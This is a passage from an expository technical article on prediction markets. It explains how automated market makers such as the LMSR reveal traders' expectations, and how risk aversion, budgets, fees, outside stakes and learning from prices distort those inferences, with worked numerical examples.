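# What a prediction market purchase reveals about a trader's expectation, and how risk aversion, budgets and learning from prices change it

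## What a purchase reveals under the three assumptions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, and the market is run or consulted for the forecast its prices give. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) uses the example of a contract that pays $1 if officials confirm avian flu in the United States by a set date. Suppose it trades at 20 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects a payoff of 30 cents, and so expects to gain by buying. Someone who puts it at 10% expects to gain by selling, which means taking the 20 cents now and promising to pay $1 if the flu is confirmed by that date.

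Economists call such a contract a security. A security's expected payoff is its average payoff under a trader's own probabilities. For a contract that pays $1 or nothing, this is the probability the trader gives to the event. Other securities pay an amount that rises and falls with some number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that the price of this kind of security represents a mean instead of a probability.

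Inferring people's beliefs from their trades has two advantages over asking them. First, traders lose money if they are wrong, whereas people can give an opinion without risking anything. Second, people whom nobody would think to ask often have useful knowledge. Chen and Pennock point out that doctors, laboratory staff, pharmacists and patients each have part of the relevant knowledge about seasonal influenza, and that public health officials need to combine it quickly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites evidence that prices on Kalshi, a large American prediction market, forecast official inflation and growth figures about as well as professional forecasters do, or better.

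An observer of a market sees only what traders did. To infer what they believe from their trades, the observer needs an account of how a person with a given belief would trade. Frongillo and Waggoner (2018), in *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, describe this as inference by revealed preference, the economist's term for working out what people think or want from what they choose. In the simplest account, a trader who cares only about expected profit, has enough money and learns nothing from the market buys until the price equals the payoff they expect, so the price at which they stop is exactly their expectation.

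The answer is exact only in a market run by an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Most large prediction markets are instead exchanges, where traders buy from and sell to one another through a list of standing orders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) counts Kalshi, the Iowa Electronic Markets and the blockchain-based Polymarket among these exchanges. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order list. Aldridge attributes the switch to trading volume, because a market maker is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce.

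Chen and Pennock (2007) observe in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that posting an order in a thin market gives away information with little chance of benefit, so traders stay away, and their absence keeps others away. A market maker lets someone trade even when no other traders are present. It also makes the trade much easier to interpret, because the trader alone chooses its size. On an exchange, somebody who buys fifty shares may have wanted five hundred and found only fifty on offer.

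### How the market maker sets its price

The standard rule for what the market maker charges uses a cost function, which Chen and Pennock put forward as the most natural way to build an automated market maker. The list q gives the total number of shares of each security that traders hold, and the cost function C(q) is the net amount they have paid to reach that position. A trader who moves the total from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), or receives money if the difference is negative. The price of a security is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of it, and the prices of all the securities together form the gradient ∇C(q). Once the outcome is known, the market maker pays the holders of the winning shares.

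*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that any market maker's prices must come from a single cost function, C, if a bundle costs the same however the trader splits up the purchase. If buying a bundle also never makes the same bundle cheaper to buy again, C must be convex, that is, it must curve upwards. Two more requirements determine which prices the market can reach: no trade may guarantee a profit, and every possible belief about the payoffs must correspond to some set of prices. For a $1 yes/no contract, the reachable prices then fill the range from 0 to 1.

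The best-known cost function belongs to the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, an invention of the economist Robin Hanson. He introduced the wider family of market scoring rules in 2003 and set out the special merits of the logarithmic version in Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. For an event with two outcomes, let q₁ be the number of "yes" shares that traders hold and q₂ the number of "no" shares. Then

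C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and the price of a "yes" share, which is the derivative of C with respect to q₁, is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to 1. Rearranging the second formula gives q₁ − q₂ = b ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of the price. Buying b "yes" shares therefore raises the log-odds by 1.

The operator chooses the liquidity parameter b, a choice Chen and Pennock's survey calls "more art than science". With b = 100, a purchase of 100 shares moves the price from 0.50 to 0.73. With b = 1,000, the same purchase moves it only to about 0.525. A large b lets traders buy or sell many shares without moving the price much, but it exposes the operator to larger losses. Starting from equal prices on N outcomes, the most an LMSR operator can lose is b ln N, or $69.31 for two outcomes and b = 100. Chen and Pennock treat this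 loss as the cost of gathering information.

### Why buying stops at the expected payoff

Take a trader who faces a market maker with q shares already sold. Let μ be the payoff the trader expects from one share, or the list of expected payoffs if there are several securities, and let δ be the number of shares the trader buys. On average the purchase will bring in δ·μ (shares times expected payoff, added up over the securities). It costs C(q + δ) − C(q). A trader who cares only about expected profit picks δ to maximise

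δ·μ − C(q + δ) + C(q).

The last term does not depend on δ. Differentiating the rest and setting the result to zero gives

∇C(q + δ) = μ.

The left side is the price after the trade, and the right side is the trader's expected payoff. Because C is convex, the price can only rise as the trader buys. Each small fraction of a share costs less than the trader expects it to pay up to this point and more beyond it, so this point maximizes the trader's expected profit. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) states the result in this form and infers that the trader reveals μ by choosing δ. An observer who knows the cost function and the position after the trade can compute the trader's belief.

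For example, an LMSR with b = 100 sells a $1 yes/no contract at a starting price of 0.50, and a trader believes the chance of "yes" is 0.80. Moving the price to 0.80 raises its log-odds from 0 to ln 4, so the trader buys 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 shares. They cost 100 × ln 2.5 = $91.63, an average of 66 cents each. The trader expects them to pay 0.80 × 138.6 = $110.90, for a profit of $19.27. The table compares this purchase with others the trader could have made.

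| Price at which the trader stops | Shares bought | Cost | Expected payoff | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $32.44 | $10.12 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $67.78 | $16.70 |
| 0.75 | 109.9 | $69.31 | $87.89 | $18.57 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.63 | $110.90 | $19.27 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | $160.94 | $175.78 | $14.83 |
| 0.95 | 294.4 | $230.26 | $235.56 | $5.30 |

Expected profit changes little near the best stopping point. A trader who stops early, at a price of 0.75, gives up only 70 cents of expected profit, under 4% of the total, but an observer who applies the formula will underestimate the trader's belief by five percentage points. In practice, quite small costs or a little carelessness could cause an error of this size.

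An observer infers the trader's belief from the final price and can learn very little from the number of shares alone. If the market had started at 0.20, the same purchase of 138.6 shares would have moved the price to 0.50, and the observer would have inferred a belief of 0.50. The trader's belief may also be mistaken. If the true chance of "yes" were 0.50, the purchase in the original example would lose $22.31 on average.

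### Only the expectation counts

The trader's objective depends on the trader's belief only through its mean, μ. A trader who is quite sure, perhaps after long study, that the chance of "yes" is 0.80 buys 138.6 shares. A trader who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.90 buys the same number. The purchase therefore reveals the mean but not how much evidence supports it.

A purchase reveals less about a trader's beliefs when the security's payoff varies continuously. Suppose a contract pays $1 for each percentage point of next year's inflation. Someone certain of 3% and someone who gives 0% and 6% a 50% chance each will make the same purchase, because both expect a payoff of $3, even though they disagree about how likely each inflation rate is. To learn more about traders' beliefs, the operator has to offer more securities.

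Abernethy and colleagues give a market with two, one paying x and the other paying x², where x is the number to forecast. Their cost function is

C(θ₁, θ₂) = −θ₁²/(4θ₂) − ½ ln(−2θ₂),

in which θ₁ and θ₂ count the shares of the two securities and θ₂ has to stay below zero (traders must, on balance, have sold the second one to the market maker). By the same derivation as before, a trader moves the first price to the expected value of x and the second to the expected value of x². The variance, the standard measure of how widely a forecast spreads around its mean, equals the expected value of x² minus the square of the mean. An observer can therefore work out both the mean and the variance from the two prices.

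Say x is inflation in percentage points, and the market stands at θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −0.5. The x security is then priced at $2 and the x² security at $5, which correspond to a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 − 4 = 1. A trader arrives who expects 3% but is much less certain, with a variance of 4. The trader's expected value of x² is 9 + 4 = 13, and the prices reach $3 and $13 at θ₁ = 0.75 and θ₂ = −0.125. To get there, the trader buys 0.375 shares of the x² security and *sells* 1.25 shares of the x security. The trader sells x despite expecting higher inflation than the market price implies, because the cost function links the two prices. Buying the x² security alone would have driven the price of the x security up to $8, far above the $3 the trader expects it to pay. An observer therefore has to look at the prices after the whole trade, since reading the sale by itself as a forecast of low inflation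 would get the sign wrong.

The cost function in this market comes from the formula for the normal distribution, or bell curve, but the trader's belief need not have that shape. Abernethy and colleagues stress that the market recovers the mean and variance of any belief for which they exist. However, it cannot elicit the variance with a single security. Frongillo and Waggoner give the reason, which a small example illustrates. Suppose one person is certain that x will be 0 and another is certain that it will be 10. Both beliefs have a variance of zero, so a payment that rewards honesty must pay more for reporting "zero" than for reporting "25", whether x turns out to be 0 or 10. A third person thinks the two values are equally likely, so the variance of that belief is 25, but reporting "zero" still pays more in either event.

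### The same incentive as a payment for forecasts

Statisticians had a way to pay a single forecaster for honesty long before automated market makers existed. A scoring rule is a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays b ln r, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The operator can add a constant to keep the payments positive.

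A market scoring rule lets many people use a scoring rule one after another. It displays a current forecast, which anyone may replace if they agree to pay the old forecast's score and receive the new one's. Under the logarithmic rule, as written in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010), a person who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p). Nobody can change the old forecast's score, so each person does best by maximising the expected score of the new one, which under a proper rule means reporting what they believe. Hanson adds that such a person should always be willing to take part, because leaving the forecast alone costs nothing and changing it to their own belief brings a positive expected gain whenever the two differ.

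This is the LMSR in another form, hence the name. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives, for either outcome i,

b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q).

When a trade moves the market from q to q′, the right-hand side changes by (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)). The first bracket is what the trader collects on the new shares if outcome i occurs, and the second is what the trader paid. The difference is the trader's net profit, which by the formula equals b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ), the market scoring rule payment. In the shared example, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.80/0.50) = $47.00 if the answer is "yes" and loses $91.63 if it is "no", since 100 × ln(0.20/0.50) = −91.63. Buying shares until the price reaches 0.80 is therefore equivalent to reporting a forecast of 0.80. Hanson credits the statistician Leonard Savage with observing in 1971 that a person facing a proper scoring rule is in effect choosing a quantity from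 a schedule of prices.

Seen this way, the expected profit has a neat expression. Suppose the trader believes μ, finds the price at p and leaves it at r. The expected profit is

b [μ ln(r/p) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

With r = μ, the bracket becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the belief from the price, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. An honest trader therefore expects to earn b times the divergence between belief and starting price: 100 × 0.1927 = $19.27 in the example. A trader who stops at some other r forgoes b times the divergence between belief and final price, which is where the 70 cents lost by stopping at 0.75 come from. Abernethy and colleagues show that the same expression holds for their general family of markets, the one with the x and x² securities included. (There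 the trader's expected profit works out at $1.31.)

The formula also shows that the market pays little for small corrections. At a price of 0.50, a trader who believes the probability is 0.99 expects to earn $63.71, while one who believes it is 0.51 expects to earn two cents. Under the three assumptions, the second trader still buys, so anyone who sees the price and doesn't trade must agree with it exactly. It would be rash to infer the same about real people who don't trade.

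### The assumptions behind the result

Abernethy and colleagues infer a trader's beliefs from a purchase by assuming that the trader is risk-neutral, does not incorporate the market's information into their own beliefs, and has no budget constraint.

The first line of the derivation assumes risk neutrality, because the trader ranks trades only by expected profit. In the example, such a trader accepts a one-in-five chance of losing $91.63 for a four-in-five chance of winning $47.00, and would accept the same gamble just as readily if both sums were a thousand times larger. Few people are risk neutral about large sums. The budget condition matters because the trader could lose the whole $91.63. A trader with less than that runs out of cash and stops buying early, and an observer cannot tell this trader from one with a lower belief.

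The remaining assumption, that the trader learns nothing from the market, keeps μ fixed. A price of 0.50 may be evidence, since earlier traders presumably knew something. A trader who treats it as evidence will revise an expectation of 0.80 before trading. They will still buy until the price equals their expectation, but that expectation now combines their private information with what they inferred from the price.

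Ruling out such learning makes the price a poor summary of what the traders as a group believe, even though the three assumptions together let each purchase reveal its trader's belief exactly. Suppose a second trader, whose belief is 0.60, follows the trader in the example. The second trader sells 98.1 shares and lowers the price to 0.60, so the price no longer reflects the first trader's belief at all. Abernethy and colleagues concede that a market of such traders does not meaningfully aggregate beliefs, because its final price is just the last trader's expectation.

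The derivation also requires the trader to be myopic, ignoring how each trade affects later ones. Chen and Pennock note that a trader who can come back may gain by bluffing, pushing the price the wrong way to profit later from other people's mistakes. Another condition is that the trader has no stake in the event outside the market. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan imagine a Florida resident who buys a contract on a severe hurricane to insure a house. The purchase reflects the resident's need for insurance as much as their expectation about the weather. Strictly, the inference fails because a dollar is worth more to the resident after a hurricane than in a quiet year, not because the resident has money outside the market. Hanson therefore requires traders to be risk-neutral and to value money equally whatever happens.

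Fees make the price at which a trader stops a less exact measure of the trader's belief. If the operator charges two cents per share, a trader who believes 0.80 stops buying at 0.78, and a trader with the same belief who found the price too high would stop selling at 0.82. Once the price stops moving, it is therefore consistent with any belief within two cents of it. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), a study of price gaps between platforms, lists fees and minimum price steps among the reasons prices for one event can differ persistently even when traders' beliefs are identical.

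A delay in payment lowers the highest price a trader will pay, as a fee would. Frongillo and Waggoner assume that traders do not mind when payments arrive, but a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere and must wait a year for settlement stops buying at about 0.76.

Shares must also be divisible. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan's result that a trader can move prices to match any belief assumes that traders can buy arbitrarily small fractions of a share. With b = 100 this hardly matters, since one share moves the price by a quarter of a cent at most. With b = 1 and only whole shares for sale, the trader in the example would buy one share and leave the price at 0.73, as would anyone whose belief lay between about 0.62 and 0.81.

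Finally, the trader has to trust the operator to settle the contract correctly. A purchase reveals an expectation about the payoff, which is an expectation about the event only if the payoff follows the event. Chen and Pennock restrict prediction markets to events with a clear outcome that people can reliably establish afterwards, such as the winner of an election as reported by a named newspaper. Suppose the trader who gives the event a probability of 0.80 also sees a 5% chance that the operator will settle the contract the wrong way round, whichever outcome occurs. The expected payoff is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. The trader stops buying at that price, which doesn't show whether the three-cent difference reflects doubt about the event or about the operator.

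## Theory: a trader who dislikes risk or has other money at stake

A risk-averse trader prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value, and so will buy fewer shares than a risk-neutral trader with the same belief. An observer who equates the final price with the trader's belief will therefore get the belief wrong, by an amount that depends on how much the trader dislikes risk.

Economists represent a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that people maximise its expected value. If the function flattens as wealth grows, losing a dollar lowers utility by more than winning one raises it, and the person is risk-averse. The exponential function, u(w) = −exp(−aw)/a, fits the LMSR most neatly. The number a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and as it falls to zero the trader becomes risk-neutral. Someone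 with a = 0.001 would pay up to $4.99 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100, while someone with a = 0.01 would pay up to $43.38.

### How far a risk-averse trader moves the price

Let π be the trader's probability for "yes", W the trader's cash, and K(δ) the cost of δ "yes" shares. The trader ends up with W + δ − K(δ) if the answer is "yes" and W − K(δ) if it is "no". Expected utility is therefore

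−(1/a) e^(−a(W − K(δ))) [π e^(−aδ) + 1 − π].

It is easier to work with the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the trader values exactly as much as the gamble:

W − K(δ) − (1/a) ln(π e^(−aδ) + 1 − π).

W adds the same amount whatever the trader buys, so a rich trader and a poor one with the same a and the same belief make the same purchase. Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, start from this property. They describe traders by risk measures, which are functions that score how risky a holding is, and require that adding a guaranteed dollar to any holding lower its score by one dollar. Exponential utility corresponds to one such measure.

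The derivative of K is the market price, so setting the derivative of the certainty equivalent to zero gives

price after the trade = π e^(−aδ) / (π e^(−aδ) + 1 − π).

The right side is what one more share is worth to a trader who already holds δ of them. It falls as δ grows while the price rises, so the two meet only once. Now write ℓ(x) for the log-odds of x, and let p be the price before the trade. The right side has log-odds ℓ(π) − aδ, and the price after the trade has log-odds ℓ(p) + δ/b. Equating them gives

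δ = b [ℓ(π) − ℓ(p)] / (1 + ab).

A risk-neutral trader would buy b [ℓ(π) − ℓ(p)] shares. The risk-averse trader buys 1/(1 + ab) times as many, which moves the log-odds of the price that fraction of the way from ℓ(p), its starting value, to ℓ(π), the log-odds of the trader's belief.

Abernethy and colleagues prove this for their general family of markets. Their expression for the certainty equivalent has misplaced constants. It is too large by a factor of *a* and includes an extra ln *a*, so making no trade appears to be worth ln *a* dollars. Neither error changes which trade is best. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, write the expected utility for the same model with the correct constants, and it leads to the same purchase.

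With b = 100, a = 0.01 and a starting price of 0.50, the fraction is one half. The trader who believes the probability is 0.80 buys 69.3 shares for $40.55, which raises the price to 0.667. The table shows the purchase at other levels of risk aversion for the same belief.

| Risk aversion a | Would pay to avoid a $100 coin toss | Shares bought | Final price | Most the trader can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
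| 0 | $0.00 | 138.6 | 0.800 | $91.63 |
| 0.001 | $4.99 | 126.0 | 0.779 | $81.68 |
| 0.005 | $24.02 | 92.4 | 0.716 | $56.53 |
| 0.01 | $43.38 | 69.3 | 0.667 | $40.55 |
| 0.02 | $66.25 | 46.2 | 0.614 | $25.75 |
| 0.05 | $86.14 | 23.1 | 0.558 | $12.22 |

By stopping at 0.667, the trader with a = 0.01 lowers the expected profit from $19.27 to $14.91 but cuts the possible loss by more than half. The smaller position has a certainty equivalent of $10.54. The full 138.6 shares have a certainty equivalent of exactly zero, so this trader is indifferent between pushing the price to 0.80 and not trading at all.

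The product ab matters because the market maker also behaves as if it were risk-averse. Chen and Pennock show that an LMSR that opens at equal prices sets the same prices as a trader with exponential utility, and matching the formulas gives that trader a risk aversion of 1/b. Each purchase is then a bet between two risk-averse parties who disagree. If a = 0.01 and b = 100, they are equally risk-averse, and the purchase moves the price halfway, in log-odds, from its starting point to the trader's probability. With a larger b, the market maker is less risk-averse than the trader, and the final price stays closer to where it started.

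The final price is enough to infer a risk-neutral trader's belief, but with risk aversion the starting price matters too. If the market opens at 0.90, the trader with a = 0.01 and a belief of 0.80 sells until the price falls to 0.857. If it opens at 0.50, the same trader buys until the price rises to 0.667.

For securities with more than two possible payoffs, the expectation alone does not determine the purchase. With the contract that pays $1 for each percentage point of inflation, someone certain of 3% faces no risk and buys until the price is $3, however large a is. Someone who gives 0% and 6% equal chances also expects $3, but with a = 0.01 and ten shares in hand would pay only $2.13 for another. Abernethy and colleagues therefore have to assume that the belief has a shape that matches the market's cost function before they can state the result for such securities. A yes/no contract doesn't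 need this assumption, because the trader's probability for "yes" determines the purchase once a is given.

### One purchase, many beliefs

Suppose three traders each face the LMSR with b = 100 at a price of 0.50. The first is risk-neutral and puts the probability at 0.667. The second has risk aversion a = 0.01 and puts it at 0.80. The third has a = 0.02 and puts it at 0.889, which is ln 8 in log-odds, and moves the price a third of the way there on the log-odds scale. All three buy 69.3 shares, pay $40.55 and leave the price at 0.667, so you can't tell from the trade record which belief the buyer held.

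Solving the formula for the belief shows how wide the range is:

ℓ(π) = ℓ(p) + (1 + ab) [ℓ(p′) − ℓ(p)],

where p′ is the final price. As a rises from zero, the belief that fits a final price of 0.667 climbs from 0.667 towards certainty. If nobody is risk-seeking, the purchase sets a lower limit on the buyer's belief and no upper limit short of 1. An observer who can rule out strong risk aversion does better. If a is at most 0.005, the belief lies between 0.667 and 0.739.

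The difficulty doesn't depend on the exponential formula. In *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, Karimi and Dimitrov study yes/no events and assume only that a trader's risk aversion, or taste for risk, lies within some bounds. They find that such a trader leaves the market price different from their own belief unless the two were already equal. They also show that if the operator doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, no market with fixed payments can induce them to report truthfully. Paying in lottery tickets instead of money can make truthful reporting possible again.

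### What would separate belief from risk aversion

If the observer knows a, the formula above recovers the belief exactly. Karimi and Dimitrov describe a similar scheme by Offerman and colleagues, who first measure each person's attitude to risk and then pay that person by a scoring rule adjusted for it. An error in measuring a leads to an error in the inferred belief. For example, an observer who takes a to be 0.01 when it is 0.02 will infer a belief of 0.80 when the trader's belief is 0.889.

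Recovering a trader's belief also depends on having the right theory of choice. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues elicited probabilities from people in experiments and corrected them twice, once assuming that people maximise expected utility and once assuming rank-dependent utility, an alternative theory in which people also distort probabilities. The two corrections gave significantly different beliefs for the same choices. They extend this result to probabilities inferred from prediction markets.

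Without knowing a, an observer could watch the same person trade at two values of b. At b = 10 and a starting price of 0.50, the three people above no longer look alike. The risk-neutral trader again stops at 0.667, the one with a = 0.01 goes on to 0.779, and the one with a = 0.02 goes on to 0.850. Suppose the log-odds move by m₁ in the first market and m₂ in the second, on purchases of δ₁ and δ₂ shares. Both trades come from the same belief, so if both markets opened at the same price,

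a = (m₂ − m₁) / (δ₁ − δ₂).

For the middle trader this is (1.260 − 0.693)/(69.3 − 12.6) = 0.01, which gives the belief of 0.80. This is consistent with Karimi and Dimitrov's impossibility result, because the trader still does not report truthfully in either market, and the observer can undo the distortion only by assuming that utility is exponential.

The trades must also not affect each other. A person who holds shares from the first market already has money at stake on the event when they enter the second. The operator can avoid this by settling only one of the two markets, chosen at random. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) uses this remedy for a similar problem with paired tasks.

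Small trading errors also distort the observer's inferences here. If the middle trader carelessly stops at 0.76 instead of 0.779 in the smaller market, the trader loses only about one cent in certainty equivalent, but the observer infers a risk aversion of 0.008 and a belief of 0.776.

A simpler approach is to make b so small that risk aversion hardly matters. At b = 1, the trader with a = 0.01 moves the price to 0.798. Karimi and Dimitrov use this relation to choose b. Given a bound on how risk-averse the traders are, the operator can look for the largest b that keeps the error tolerable. In the exponential model, an operator who believes that no trader's a exceeds 0.01, and wants every trader to move the price at least nine-tenths of the way to their belief, can set b as high as 11.

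However, a small b also has drawbacks. At b = 1, even a risk-neutral trader who believes the probability is 0.80 expects to earn only 19 cents, which may be too little to justify forming a careful opinion. Karimi and Dimitrov add that low liquidity can make the price swing widely from trade to trade.

### A trader who comes back

Shares from an earlier purchase make another share worth less to the trader. As derived above, holding δ shares has the same effect as lowering the log-odds of the trader's belief by aδ. Abernethy and colleagues call this adjusted belief the trader's effective belief. They prove that a trader who returns with δ shares acts exactly like a newcomer who has no shares and holds the effective belief. The amount the trader paid for the earlier shares doesn't matter, for the same reason that the amount of cash they hold doesn't.

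After buying 69.3 shares, the trader with a = 0.01 and a belief of 0.80 has an effective belief of 0.667, which equals the market price, so the trader has no reason to trade again immediately. If other people then push the price back to 0.50, the trader still believes 0.80 but moves the price only halfway back to 0.667 in log-odds, buying 34.7 shares and leaving the price at 0.586. An observer who assumes risk neutrality would wrongly conclude that the trader's belief had dropped from 0.667 to 0.586. An observer who knows a but overlooks the earlier shares would wrongly infer a drop from 0.80 to 0.667.

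Even the direction of a trade can be misleading, because a trader may sell shares they think are underpriced. Suppose other people had instead raised the price to 0.75. The trader believes the probability is 0.80, but sells 20.3 shares and brings the price down to 0.710. The trader gives up some expected profit to reduce the amount at risk, whereas a newcomer with the same belief would have bought.

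An observer can also measure risk aversion from traders who return to buy again. If the price has gone back to its starting point and the trader's belief is the same, the second purchase is 1/(1 + ab) times the first. Here it is half as large, so ab = 1 and a = 0.01. The condition about belief is hard to meet, though, because whoever pushed the price back to 0.50 may have known something, and a trader who suspects this will buy less for that reason too.

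### Money at stake outside the market

The contract may not be the trader's only interest in the event. Let s be the amount by which the trader's other wealth is higher if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". It enters the calculation just as shares do, since a "yes" share is also worth a dollar more in one case than in the other. The log-odds of the effective belief become

ℓ(π) − a(δ + s).

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) give the version for any number of outcomes in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*. They multiply each outcome's probability by e^(−ax), where x is the trader's total wealth if that outcome occurs, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

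Suppose a trader with a = 0.01 and a belief of 0.80 will lose $100 if the event happens. Then s = −100, which adds 1 to the log-odds, so the trader acts as if their belief were 0.916. If the price starts at 0.50 and the trader has no shares, they buy 119.3 shares and move the price to 0.767. The purchase is partly insurance, because the shares pay out when the $100 loss occurs.

A stake in the other direction reduces the purchase and can turn it into a sale. For example, an employee trading in a company's internal market believes a product has a 0.80 probability of shipping on time, has a = 0.01, and will receive a $200 bonus if the product ships on time. The employee's effective belief is 0.351, so the employee sells 30.7 shares and pushes the price down to 0.424. Colleagues would be wrong to read the sale as inside knowledge of a delay, since the employee expects the product to ship on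 time.

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that keeping the payments for a forecast small makes an expert's attitude to risk negligible only if the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, is independent of the event. They were responding to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who had argued that small payments were enough for practical purposes, an assumption he called the hypothesis of rigidity.

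Making b small brings the final price closer to the *effective* belief. For the trader who stands to lose $100, lowering b from 100 to 1 raises the final price from 0.767 to 0.914, because caution about the purchase happened to offset most of the effect of the stake at b = 100 but no longer does at b = 1.

Their fuller treatment, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares an expert's actual probability π with the stated probability p when the expert is paid by scoring rules, promissory notes or lotteries. If utility is linear in money, p equals π under all three methods, whatever else the expert has at stake. If utility is not linear and the expert has no other stakes, p still equals π under lotteries, but under scoring rules and promissory notes it does so only in the limit as the payments shrink to zero. If utility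 is not linear and the expert has other stakes, p can differ from π under all three methods. An LMSR trade is equivalent to a report under a scoring rule, so the results for scoring rules apply to it.

Kadane and colleagues describe the results as particularly extreme when there is a market at equilibrium, and the effective-belief formula suggests how extreme they can be. Suppose the trader with a belief of 0.80 and a = 0.01 can also buy or sell any number of the same shares for 60 cents on a large exchange. The trader buys 98.1 shares there, at which point another is worth 60 cents to them. The LMSR still offers shares at 50 cents, so the trader buys those until the price reaches 0.60 and resells them on the exchange. Someone who believed 0.70 or 0.95 would hold a different number of shares on the exchange but would also leave the LMSR at 0.60, so the purchase from the LMSR reveals the exchange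 price and nothing about the trader's belief.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, distinguish three sources of bias under scoring rules: larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge a forecast with another action. In the exponential model, larger payments raise ab, while stakes and hedges change s.

Watching a person trade at several values of b can identify a but not s. For example, if a = 0.01 for both traders, one who believes 0.80 and has no stake has the same effective belief as one who believes 0.595 and will lose $100 if the event happens. The two therefore make the same purchase at every starting price and every b. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) makes the point for choices in general that two people can have identical preferences and different beliefs, so ordinary data on choices cannot be used to test whether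 somebody has a stake.

The stake also doesn't have to be a sum of money. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the Florida homeowner after a hurricane as in a quiet year, they act as if the odds of a hurricane were twice what they believe. A belief of 0.80 then produces a final price of 0.889 even if the homeowner is risk-neutral, because the doubling does not depend on a.

An additional task can show whether a person's stated probability is too high, too low or accurate, though not the size of any error. *Identification of misreported beliefs* asks people for a forecast and also offers them a choice between two lotteries. Their choice shows whether an extra gain is worth more to them if the event happens or if it does not, which indicates the direction of any error in the forecast.

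Hanson accepts the theoretical problem, citing Kadane and Winkler, but notes that weather forecasters, economists and risk analysts have used simple scoring rules successfully for years without correcting for it. A forecaster who is paid a little for predicting rain probably has no large stake in whether it rains. That is harder to assume of an employee who bets on their own project, or an investor who uses an election contract to protect a portfolio.

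### Other attitudes to risk

Exponential utility implies that someone with $1,000 and someone with $1 million can be equally afraid of losing $100. Many economists prefer functions under which people take larger risks as they grow richer. The best known is log utility, which values wealth by its logarithm. A trader with log utility stakes wealth by the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets that gamblers and investors also use. For this trader the final price satisfies

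p′/(1 − p′) = [π/(1 − π)] × (wealth if "no")/(wealth if "yes"),

where both amounts include the result of the trade. Buying "yes" shares makes the last ratio less than 1, and so the price stops short of the belief.

The equation has no closed-form solution for the LMSR. Yu and colleagues find the same for power utilities more generally, except in special cases such as a market maker and traders who share the same attitude to risk. Numerical solutions with b = 100 and a belief of 0.80 show that a trader with $100 buys 65.9 shares and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.659, while a trader with $1,000 moves it to 0.779. These results are close to the exponential ones for a = 0.01 and a = 0.001, because the risk aversion of a trader with log utility is one divided by wealth. By the same rule, a trader with $10,000 would stop at about 0.798. If people really did treat small bets as a tiny part of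 their total wealth, risk aversion would have little effect on a market of this size, and would matter much only when the possible losses were a sizeable share of what traders own.

Risk-seeking traders, who prefer a gamble to a sure sum with the same expected value, have a negative a and push the price past their belief. With a = −0.002 and b = 100, the fraction 1/(1 + ab) is 1.25, and a trader who believes 0.80 buys 173.3 shares and pushes the price to 0.850. A trader with the same a who stops at 0.667 has a belief of only 0.635. If the buyer might be risk-seeking, a purchase that ends at 0.667 shows only that the buyer's belief was above the starting price of 0.50, not that it was at least 0.667, and even this holds only if the buyer had no earlier shares and no outside stake. If a is −0.01 or lower, the formula gives no stopping point. Each share the trader buys makes the next one more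 attractive, by at least as much as the price rises, so the trader keeps buying until the money runs out.

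## Theory: payment rules that work for any attitude to risk

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that Karimi and Dimitrov's impossibility result also holds for a single forecaster: no fixed payment in money makes everyone honest when attitudes to risk are unknown. Suppose someone who reports the probability r receives g₁(r) dollars if the event happens and g₀(r) dollars if it does not. For a person with belief π to do best by reporting π, a tiny change in the report must leave expected utility unchanged:

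π u′(g₁(π)) g₁′(π) + (1 − π) u′(g₀(π)) g₀′(π) = 0.

Rearranging gives

u′(g₀(π)) / u′(g₁(π)) = −π g₁′(π) / [(1 − π) g₀′(π)].

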